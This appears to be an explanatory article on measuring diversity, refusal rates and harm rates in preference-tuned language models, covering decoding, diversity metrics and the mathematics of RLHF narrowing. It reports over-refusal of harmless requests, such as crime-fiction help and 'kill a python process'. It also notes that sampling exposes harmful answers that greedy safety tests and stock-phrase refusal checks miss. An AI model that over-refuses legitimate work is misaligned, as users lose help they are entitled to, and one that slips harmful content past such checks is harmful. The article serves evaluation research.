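# Measuring output diversity and risk in preference-tuned language models

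## What do diversity, refusal and risk mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then adjust it to work as an assistant. One such adjustment is preference tuning, in which developers collect judgements about which of several answers is better and train the model to give more answers like the better ones. Some of the most widely used assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with a form of preference tuning, as Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

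Preference tuning can make a model's repeated answers to the same question more alike. It can also make the model refuse more requests, including some it had no reason to refuse, and make dangerous answers rarer or, if the tuning goes badly, more common. Researchers measure these effects as diversity, refusal rate and harm rate. All three measures only make sense for a model that can give more than one answer to the same question.

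### One prompt, many answers

A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. At each step of its answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Picking a token from those probabilities is a separate decision, known as decoding, which is why Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word". The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt.

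Aboulalaâ compares decoding to throwing a dart at a line, on which each candidate token has a piece whose length is proportional to its probability. Greedy decoding uses no dart and always takes the longest piece, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time, barring small numerical differences between machines. Sampling takes the piece the dart hits, so likely tokens come up often and unlikely ones occasionally, and the same prompt can give quite different answers.

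Temperature is a setting that changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. The model starts from a raw score z for each token, and the probability of token i at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has just read a request for a refund and has four possible next moves, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

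| Next move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

With greedy decoding, the model looks up the order every time. With sampling at temperature 1, it does something else in about 36% of draws. The last row shows that changing only the temperature raises the least likely move from one draw in a thousand to almost one in twelve.

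These small departures add up over a long answer because each chosen token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it. If the leading token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, sampling reproduces the first ten tokens of the greedy answer about once in 2,900 attempts. The greedy answer is only one of a very large number of possible answers, and it is not a typical one.

Safety tests that use only greedy decoding can miss harmful answers that a model gives when sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without any trick wording. Under greedy decoding, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary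 users make far fewer than 10,000 attempts, and for many of these requests the chance of a harmful answer on a single attempt was tiny, but the greedy test had made it seem to be zero.

Studies use different sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues used temperature 1. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used temperature 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.95, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Diversity scores and harm rates depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, so comparing studies with different settings can mislead.

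### Where the distribution comes from

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in ordinary text. A base model continues whatever text it receives and "does not answer you", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions, which teaches it to follow instructions rather than just continue text. Karouzos and colleagues studied this and other training stages in Olmo 3, an openly released model family. The developers fine-tuned one version on about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other language models.

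Preference tuning comes next, in one of two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. As is common practice, Kirk and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted too far from its SFT version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without needing new answers during training.

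Some developers add a further round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for example whether code passes its tests. This is not strictly preference tuning, because nobody judges which answer is better. But a finished assistant has often been through all of these stages, so comparing it with the base model shows only their combined effect.

All of the later stages move probability towards some answers and away from others. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that this narrowing is intentional, because developers want good behaviour to be reliable and bad behaviour to be rare. But it can also make legitimate alternatives less likely.

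### Sixteen answers to one request

Suppose a novelist asks a model to invent a con artist for a crime novel and describe the swindle he runs. She samples 16 answers.

Seven of them feature a charming art dealer who sells forged paintings to rich widows. His name and the city change, but the story is the same. Four others each tell a different story, about a false medium, a bogus charity, a man who sells one racehorse to three buyers, and a dealer in counterfeit wine. In four more, the model declines, saying it cannot help with fraud. The last answer describes an email fraudster and includes the full, ready-to-send text of a message that would trick real people into giving up their banking details.

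The seven art dealers are a realistic example. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, asked a tuned model, Qwen3-4B, to invent a monster for a game set underground. All ten answers described a translucent child-spirit and traced its origin to a lost child, with names such as Hollow Echo and Hollow Glimmer.

Diversity describes how much the answers differ from one another. A crude way to measure it is to sort the 16 answers into kinds and count the kinds. This gives seven here: the art dealer, the four one-off stories, the email fraud and the refusal. Whether a refusal should count as a kind of answer is debatable. Another measure is the average distance between answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the chance that two independently drawn answers match. Some researchers count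 only the answers that pass a quality test, which *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) calls effective diversity.

The novelist's 16 answers all respond to one prompt, so they show within-prompt diversity. Across-prompt diversity describes how much answers to different prompts differ. A model could give every novelist the same art dealer and still give cooks, lawyers and programmers entirely different answers. To measure both kinds, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They scored each set of 16 for within-prompt diversity, then scored the 500 first answers together for across-prompt diversity. The two measures can rank models differently. *ORPO* (2024), which introduced a preference-tuning method of that name, compared it with DPO on a small model called Phi-2. The ORPO version gave more uniform answers to any single prompt, but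 its answers varied more from one prompt to the next.

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, either openly or by evasion. The novelist received four, a refusal rate of 25%. Refusals tend to look alike. Of 91 refusals that the model Qwen2.5 gave to harmful prompts under greedy decoding, 87 opened with the same words of apology, according to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026). But a model that refuses a prompt once need not refuse it every time. When the same researchers took prompts that drew a refusal under greedy decoding and sampled at temperature 2, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began like any known refusal. (An unfamiliar opening does not prove that the model complied, only that a simple check for stock phrases would miss whatever followed.)

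Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. The standard example is the computing question "How to kill a python process", which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses to show how a model can react to the word "kill" and miss the innocent meaning. Identifying over-refusal requires reading the request as well as the answer, because the same apology can be right for one request and wrong for another. Asking for help with crime fiction is legitimate, so all four refusals the novelist received count as over-refusals.

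A harmful answer is one that could contribute to real damage, such as the ready-made fraud email. Experiments use a narrower definition, in which an answer is harmful if a judge, usually another model, labels it so. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. A lower cut-off would have counted at least as many. With one harmful answer in 16, the novelist's harm rate is 6.25%. This is an unreliable estimate of the underlying probability, and a second batch of 16 might easily contain no harmful answers.

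Refusal and harm are not two ends of one scale. Eleven of the 16 answers are neither refusals nor harmful. The three figures are also free to move independently, as a few changes to the batch make clear:

| The 16 answers | Kinds of answer | Refusal rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sampled | 7 | 25% | 6.25% |
| The email fraud becomes a harmless new story | 7 | 25% | 0% |
| The four refusals become four copies of one harmless new story | 7 | 0% | 6.25% |
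| Six of the seven art dealers become six harmless new stories | 13 | 25% | 6.25% |

### Who needs diversity, and who needs low risk

The novelist wants ideas, and seven versions of one idea are little more useful to her than a single version. The same is true for anyone who uses a model to brainstorm or come up with hypotheses.

Some researchers who use models to produce synthetic data want a model to stand in for a population of survey respondents. The model's answers should then vary as much as that population's answers do, neither less nor more. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* notes that such a stand-in has to capture the range of views that a varied group of people holds. Skobelev and colleagues compared four models with real survey data and found that three of them repeated themselves too much. In the median case, two answers from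 the same model coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers. On programming problems, however, some models' solutions varied more than those of human programmers.

Diversity also matters for methods that sample many solutions to one problem. A program may generate 16 attempts at a mathematics question and take the most common answer, or a tester may count the question as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeds. Karouzos and colleagues point out that both methods lose their value when the attempts are all alike, since if one is wrong, the rest are wrong too.

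Low risk matters most to those who run a model at scale and to the people who receive its harmful answers. Angell and colleagues calculate that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each query means one harmful answer a day on average. Risk also matters to people who want diversity, because someone who draws 16 answers in search of a new idea has 16 chances to get a harmful one.

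A tuning experiment that reports only one of the three figures supports fewer conclusions than it may seem to. A model can have a low harm rate and still be useless, because a model that refuses everything never does harm. A fall in the refusal rate is good if the model has stopped turning away novelists but bad if it has started helping fraudsters, and the rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

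A diversity score alone is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Samuel and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B with two methods meant to restore variety, DDPO and their own ReDiPO, using prompts from the same source and the same number of steps. DDPO increased diversity more, raising the average number of distinct answers in a batch from 2.56 to 6.83, compared with 5.88 for ReDiPO. But the DDPO model also gave harmful answers to 29.6% of a separate set of harmful requests, up from 4.2% for the original model. The ReDiPO model did so for 7.5%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

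## How is output diversity calculated, and what does each measure miss?

Samuel and colleagues measured diversity by counting the distinct answers in a batch. Other measures count words, compare meanings, or use the model's probabilities instead of the text. A tuned model can score as more diverse than its base model on one measure and less diverse on another. In the formulas below, K is the number of answers in a batch.

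### Counting words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The oldest and simplest measures pool all the answers and ask how many of their n-grams are different:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

The score runs from just above 0 to 1. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, describe it as the de facto standard for comparing dialogue systems but show that it penalises long texts. Psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's speech had found this problem decades earlier. Every word adds to the total, but only a new word adds to the count of different words. If the first 100 words of a text include 65 different ones and the next 100 add 35 more, the ratio drops from 0.65 to 0.50, although nothing about the writing has changed. Liu and colleagues drew texts of various lengths from one fixed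 distribution of words and found that the score fell sharply as length grew. A developer could therefore raise the score by making a model write shorter responses.

Their replacement, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), changes the denominator:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]),

where N is the number of different tokens, C the total number of tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different tokens one would expect from C random draws if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. A single draw misses a given token with probability (V − 1)/V, and all C draws miss it with that probability raised to the power C. One minus the result is the chance that the token turns up at least once, and multiplying by V adds up those chances over the vocabulary. Because this is an expected count and not a maximum, EAD can exceed 1. Ten different tokens from a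 vocabulary of ten score 1.54. Karouzos and colleagues cap the score at 1 and average it over n-grams of one to five tokens.

EAD barely corrects for length in small batches, such as 16 short answers to one prompt. With the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used in their simulation, 1,000 random draws should produce about 984 different tokens, so EAD and distinct-1 differ by less than 2%. The correction matters much more for collections of thousands of answers, but even there it isn't perfect. EAD still fell with length on text from Twitter, possibly because the site's length limit makes people pack more into fewer words.

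Self-BLEU compares the answers with each other. BLEU is a score from machine translation for how many of a text's n-grams (usually from one to four tokens long) also occur in reference texts, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU takes each answer in turn and uses all the others as its references:

Self-BLEU = (1/K) × Σ BLEU(answer i, all other answers).

This measure runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means low diversity. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Liu and colleagues list this as a drawback, but it hardly matters for 16 answers.

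All of these measures work on wording, so paraphrases defeat them. Here are two batches of plots for the novelist's con artist:

| Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|
| A charming dealer sells forged paintings to rich widows. | He sells the widow a painting that does not exist. |
| Wealthy bereaved women buy fake canvases from one smooth merchant. | He sells the banker a racehorse that does not exist. |
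| Some suave gallery owner cheats moneyed dowagers with counterfeit art. | He sells the vicar a hospital that does not exist. |

Batch A tells one plot three times, but none of its 29 words repeats. Its distinct-1 and distinct-2 are therefore both 1 and its Self-BLEU is 0, the best possible scores. The novelist would rank Batch B higher because it has three different swindles, but only 14 of its 30 words are different, so its distinct-1 is 0.47. Its distinct-2 is 17/27, or 0.63.

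Something similar happens with real models. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues measured an EAD of 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.80 for the finished version that reasons before it answers, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that tuned models use varied vocabulary and phrasing to express the same content. Part of the rise in EAD may also come from the tuned model no longer repeating itself within a story. Distinct n-grams are counted across the pooled text, so a model that loops on a phrase within one story scores lower even if no two of its stories are alike. Base models are prone to this repetition. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had to give theirs the first 20 tokens of a human story because they otherwise often produced repetitive text or no story at all.

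### Comparing meanings

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if the texts are unrelated. Mean pairwise distance averages this over every pair of answers:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(e(i), e(j)),

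where e(i) is the vector for answer i and the sum runs over all pairs. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. A score near 0 means that the answers all say much the same thing, and a score near 1 means that they are unrelated.

The Vendi Score starts from the same similarities but gives a number of answers instead of an average distance. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where a population divided evenly among five species has a diversity of five, and an uneven one has less. Texts don't come sorted into species, so they use the table of similarities between all pairs, S, in which every answer has a similarity of 1 with itself:

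VS = exp(−Σ λ(i) log λ(i)),

where the λ(i) are the eigenvalues of S divided by K. Roughly, each eigenvalue gives the share of the batch that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The shares add up to 1, so the formula can treat them like the shares of species in a population. The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they have nothing in common.

Suppose the novelist has four answers, two about the art dealer and two about the racehorse, with these similarities:

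| | Art dealer 1 | Art dealer 2 | Racehorse 1 | Racehorse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art dealer 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Art dealer 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Racehorse 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Racehorse 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Of the six pairs, two have a similarity of 0.9 and four have a similarity of 0, so the mean similarity is 0.3 and the mean pairwise distance is 0.7.

For the Vendi Score, the table splits into two separate blocks, one for each swindle. A two-by-two block with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it has eigenvalues 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Dividing by four gives 0.475 and 0.025 for each block. The entropy is −2 × 0.475 × log 0.475 − 2 × 0.025 × log 0.025 = 0.892, and exp(0.892) = 2.44. The batch counts as a little over two answers, which is about right for two stories told twice with small changes.

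Another batch has four different stories, and every pair has a similarity of 0.3. The mean pairwise distance is again 0.7, but the eigenvalues, after division by four, are 0.475 and three of 0.175, which gives a Vendi Score of 3.56. The mean distance is the same for both batches because, in the earlier one, the large distances between the art dealer stories and the racehorse stories offset the small distances between near-duplicates.

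Friedman and Dieng found this failure in programs that generate molecules. Average dissimilarity ranked one program among the most diverse, while the Vendi Score ranked it last. That program's molecules were mostly unlike each other but included clusters of identical or nearly identical ones. Average dissimilarity also rises more slowly as diversity grows. Going from four equally common, unrelated kinds to eight doubles the Vendi Score but raises their version of the average only from 0.75 to 0.875.

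The Vendi Score depends on the similarities it is calculated from. Karouzos and colleagues calculated it from the same embeddings as their mean pairwise distance, and noted that they therefore expected the two to agree and did not count the agreement as independent confirmation. The Vendi Score also gives random noise a high score, as do the other measures that work without reference texts, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

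### Contradictions, kinds of answer and next tokens

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For a pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues took a classifier's probability that one follows from the other, subtracted the probability that they contradict, and averaged over both orders. If s(i, j) is the result, the diversity score is

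D(NLI) = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ s(i, j).

The score is 0 when every answer follows from every other, 1 when the answers are logically unrelated, and 2 when they all contradict each other. The classifiers learn from single sentences, so the researchers compared first sentence with first sentence, second with second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore seem unrelated. High scores are also hard to interpret. On questions about contested values, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 1.04 and the version that answers directly scored 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the 1.04 came from a real range of opinions or from incoherence.

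Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, went back to counting kinds of answer, with a practical rule for what makes two answers different. They differ if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. Given k answers, the measure is

distinct-k = the number of different classes among c(1), …, c(k),

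where c(i) is the class of answer i. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with distinct-n.) A program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with a random member of every existing class, and puts it in the first class that matches or starts a new one.

The researchers trained the classifier for this on 1,000 pairs they had labelled themselves, and it agreed with their labels on 79 of 100 further pairs. That error rate matters because each answer goes through several comparisons. If a classifier wrongly separated one equivalent pair in ten, and its errors were independent, it would split ten equivalent answers into two or more kinds about 61% of the time. Distinct-k also ignores how common each kind is. It gives a score of 2 to nine copies of one story and one of another, and the same score to five copies of each. The Vendi Score, with a similarity of 1 within each kind and 0 between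 them, is 1.38 for the first set and 2 for the second.

The branching factor needs no comparison of texts at all. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers and N is the length of an answer in tokens. If a model had B equally likely tokens to choose from at each of N steps, it could produce B^N equally likely answers, and B is the number that gives this imaginary model the same total uncertainty as the real one. It runs from 1, where the model has no choice, up to the size of the vocabulary. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt. They calculated the full entropy at each step for short answers and, to save computing, used the probabilities of the tokens actually drawn for long ones. Base versions of Llama models usually had a branching factor two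 to five times that of the tuned versions. At the start of an answer the gap could be as large as 12 against 1.2.

Those numbers measure variety in tokens, and it is hard to infer variety in meaning from them. Even a branching factor as low as 1.2 is equivalent, over 200 tokens, to about seven quadrillion (7 × 10^15) equally likely texts, any number of which could be rewordings of the art dealer example. Outputs can also differ in meaning when the branching factor is close to 1. If a model picks its first token by coin toss and then recites one of two completely different 200-token stories, its branching factor is 1.003.

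### Longer answers and shorter answers

Length affects other measures besides distinct-n. The branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, because each token narrows the options for the next. A model that writes longer answers therefore tends to have a lower average, even if its first 100 tokens are just as open as those of a model that writes shorter ones. Peeperkorn and colleagues warn that n-gram diversity can be too high for a set with longer texts that contain many different words, and too low for short texts that repeat themselves.

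The problem gets worse when developers use a diversity score to choose training data. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) had models write very short stories and then redraft them to be less repetitive, which gave 200,000 pairs of stories per model. They then selected 3,000 pairs for preference tuning using DivPO, an existing method that selects preferred answers that are more diverse than the rejected ones. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, in a task that asked for only five sentences. When they also required the two stories in each pair to be within five words of each other in length, the average difference was 1.35 words. A model tuned on the DivPO pairs would be trained to write shorter stories as well as more varied ones, and both changes would raise its score on a length-sensitive measure.

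Karouzos and colleagues concluded that length couldn't explain their results. Answers to grade-school mathematics problems and to questions about common misconceptions were almost equally long, at 137 and 142 words, but had average embedding distances of 0.13 and 0.26. This is good evidence that length doesn't determine diversity across tasks, but weaker evidence about two models on the same task, which is what a tuning experiment compares. For that comparison, researchers need to use answers of similar length, or at least publish the lengths.

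### Agreement with people

To test diversity measures against human judgment, Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate the variety in sets of 15 replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the workers' ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. On film subtitles, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.65. EAD did better both times, but the comparison covered only ten systems. The researchers had also removed workers whose scores correlated too weakly with the average, so the remaining raters largely agreed with each other.

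Zhang and colleagues tried using the overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE, and the embedding-based BERTScore, to predict whether people would call two answers equivalent. The predictions diverged from human judgement, so they trained their own classifier. They also cite earlier work by Tevet and Berant, who found that existing measures often correlate poorly with people's judgements of how much content varies.

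Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note that ratings are expensive, practical only for small sets, and easily influenced by text quality. Instead of using ratings, they built collections of 10,000 texts whose diversity they controlled. Each series of five collections varied one property: the number of categories, how evenly the texts were spread across them, or how different the categories were from each other. A good measure should rank the five collections correctly by diversity.

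Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on artificial data points, but its average correlation with the correct order dropped by roughly half on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, was the best of the 21 measures and averaged 0.88 on the same sentences. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Su and colleagues recommend against using mean pairwise distance at all. Their evidence is strong for large collections of sentences, but they did not test paragraphs or whole documents, and a batch of 16 long answers contains fewer, longer texts. No measure in their tests responded to only one of the three kinds of change, so a single diversity score can't show which one occurred.

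### The wrong embedding model

An embedding-based score also depends on the embedding model, so the same mean pairwise distance can mean different things in studies that use different models. Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with other models. With one, mean pairwise distance improved from weak to reasonable at detecting both the number of categories and their evenness. With another of similar size, it detected evenness well but was still weak at detecting the number of categories. A fourth model, built to represent writing style, was no use for detecting differences in topic.

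General sentence-embedding models are meant for prose rather than program code, so Karouzos and colleagues added two measures for code. One is the distance between embeddings from UniXcoder, a model made for code. The other breaks each program into the pieces of its grammatical structure and calculates the share of pieces that two programs don't have in common. They applied both measures only to programs that passed their tests.

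After DPO, correct programs from the direct-answer version of Olmo 3 were more alike by embedding distance but less alike by structural distance. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the embedding distance between correct programs fell from 0.179 to 0.118, while the structural distance rose from 0.683 to 0.777. The same thing happened on a second set, HumanEval. The share of correct programs on MBPP barely changed, from 32% to 33%, so a change in how many programs qualified is unlikely to be the reason.

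### Shared structure in different stories

Two stories can have different words, characters and plots but the same structure. One might follow a lost dog and the other a bankrupt baker, yet both might begin with a quiet morning, move into despair and end in consolation. A reader who sees ten such stories will notice the pattern. Word counts and embedding distances would probably show the two stories as quite different, and distinct-k would count them as two because their plots differ.

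*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines two such patterns in creative writing: the emotional arc, or how feeling rises and falls over a story, and the type of opening. Both became less varied in tuned models, even when the tuning used techniques designed to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those techniques successful based on word counts and embeddings. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data contain slight, unstated preferences for certain arcs and openings, and that training exploits and amplifies them. If so, a technique that preserves variety in wording and topic may not reduce the pressure toward certain structures.

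*Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research on fiction for tracking repeated tokens and embedding distances without specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. It measures theme, emotion and style instead, but this requires researchers to choose the properties in advance. A study of emotional arcs would detect their loss but miss that a model always tells its stories in the first person.

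### One prompt or many

For mean pairwise distance, a short formula shows why within-prompt and across-prompt scores can rank models differently. If all vectors have length 1, then on average

across-prompt distance = within-prompt distance + ½ × (separation between prompts).

The separation is the average squared distance between the mean vectors of the answers to two different prompts, so it measures how much the model's typical answer changes with the prompt. The across-prompt score therefore mixes the model's variety with its responsiveness to the prompt.

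Suppose one model has a within-prompt distance of 0.30 and a separation of 0.20, which gives an across-prompt distance of 0.40. A second model almost always gives the same answer to a given prompt but tailors that answer closely to the prompt. Its within-prompt distance is 0.10 and its separation is 0.80, which gives an across-prompt distance of 0.50. The first model is more diverse by within-prompt distance, and the second is more diverse by across-prompt distance. The ORPO and DPO versions of Phi-2 showed this pattern, with the ORPO version as the second model. A strong house style would instead shrink the separation, because every answer would have the same tone and layout whatever the question.

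Within-prompt and across-prompt scores sometimes differ because researchers calculated them differently. Peeperkorn and colleagues used the Vendi Score within prompts. Across prompts, they used measures that need large samples and compare the model's stories with 2,650 human ones. One of these measures, called recall, is the share of human stories that fall close to something the model wrote. Diversity fell after tuning at both levels, but if the results had disagreed, it would have been hard to tell whether the level or the measure was responsible. The within-prompt samples also began with 50 different human openings, which add some variety that doesn't come from the model.

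The table lists what affects each score and what each measure misses. All of the measures count a refusal like any other answer, and none accounts for answer quality.

| Measure | Range | What moves it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0 to 1 | New wording; shorter answers | Paraphrases of one idea |
| EAD | 0 to above 1, unless capped | New wording, with a correction for length | Paraphrases; most of the length effect in small batches |
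| Self-BLEU | 0 to 1 (high means less diverse) | Phrases shared between answers | Paraphrases |
| Mean pairwise distance | About 0 to 1 | Average difference in meaning, according to the embedding model | Clusters of near-duplicates; shared story structure |
| NLI diversity | 0 to 2 | Contradictions between sentences in the same position | Same points in a different order; whether a contradiction is a real difference of opinion |
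| Vendi Score | 1 to K | Number of unlike groups and how even they are | Anything the chosen similarity leaves out |
| Distinct-k | 1 to k | Number of answers that would be useful to see separately | How common each kind is; how far apart the kinds are |
| Branching factor | 1 to vocabulary size | Number of likely next tokens | Whether a different token changes the meaning |

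## Does preference tuning make outputs less diverse, and why?

A fully trained assistant's answers to the same prompt usually vary less in meaning than its base model's. Preference tuning causes part of this loss of diversity, and a few lines of algebra show how. The experiments are harder to interpret because assistants also go through supervised fine-tuning, which in some models removes more diversity than preference tuning does.

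### The mathematics of narrowing

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Training then looks for the distribution π over answers that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, the reference distribution, which is normally the SFT model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

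Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With this substitution, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π*. In the ideal tuned model, each answer's probability is therefore its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

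The effect of β is easiest to see with two answers that the reference model considers equally likely. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater prefers one answer to another are exp(r(1) − r(2)). Odds of 60 to 40 then correspond to a reward difference of log 1.5, or about 0.405. After tuning, the odds of the model giving the first answer are

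π*(1) / π*(2) = exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, as often as raters choose it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the first answer 98% of the time. The table shows how often the tuned model gives the first answer for several splits of opinion.

| Raters who prefer the first answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
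|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

This would lower a diversity score. If the two answers are a distance d apart, two random samples from the model are on average 2p(1 − p)d apart, where p is the probability of the first answer. This average is 0.5d for the reference model and 0.03d for the model tuned with β = 0.1, a drop of 93%.

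Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that practitioners typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. They interpret the formula using social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences. With β in that range, RLHF and DPO turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In their example, opinion on the best way to reduce income inequality splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% across four multiple-choice options. If the reference model treated the options as equally likely and the rewards matched those shares, a model tuned with β = 0.1 would choose the majority's option more than 99.99% of the time, even though 45% of people prefer a different one.

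Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why raters disagree. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Amplification cancels out such errors, as a majority vote would, but it removes legitimate answers when raters disagree because their values or tastes differ.

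Slocum and colleagues also apply the formula to wording. They argue that even if a person barely cares which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, the optimal model would choose one of them nearly all the time. This is about right at β = 0.01 but too strong at β = 0.1, the upper end of their range, where a 51–49 preference becomes only a 60–40 split. An exact tie leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged at any β.

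### A taste for the typical

Diversity can also fall when raters agree. Skobelev and colleagues describe a 2025 finding by Zhang and others (a different group from the one behind *NoveltyBench*) that when two responses are equally correct, raters tend to favour the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. This preference for familiar, conventional text is called typicality bias. Because of it, even a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly will reward conventional answers.

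The formula shows what this does to diversity. Suppose the reward is a measure of true quality, u(y), plus a small bonus for typicality, ε log π_ref(y). Then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + ε/β) exp(u(y)/β).

Even among answers of equal quality, tuning now raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which favours whatever was already common. If ε is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the power is 1.5. Two equally good plots that the reference model produced in a ratio of 9 to 1 would then appear at 27 to 1, and the rarer one would fall from 10% of the stories to under 4%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a slight preference for the familiar could make the novelist's art dealer even more common in the same way.

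When the reward comes from an automatic check, however, reinforcement learning can in principle remove errors without changing the balance between correct methods. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. A model that originally solved a problem with algebra 50% of the time, solved it with a diagram 10% of the time and failed the other 40% would almost stop failing, but it would still use algebra five times as often as diagrams.

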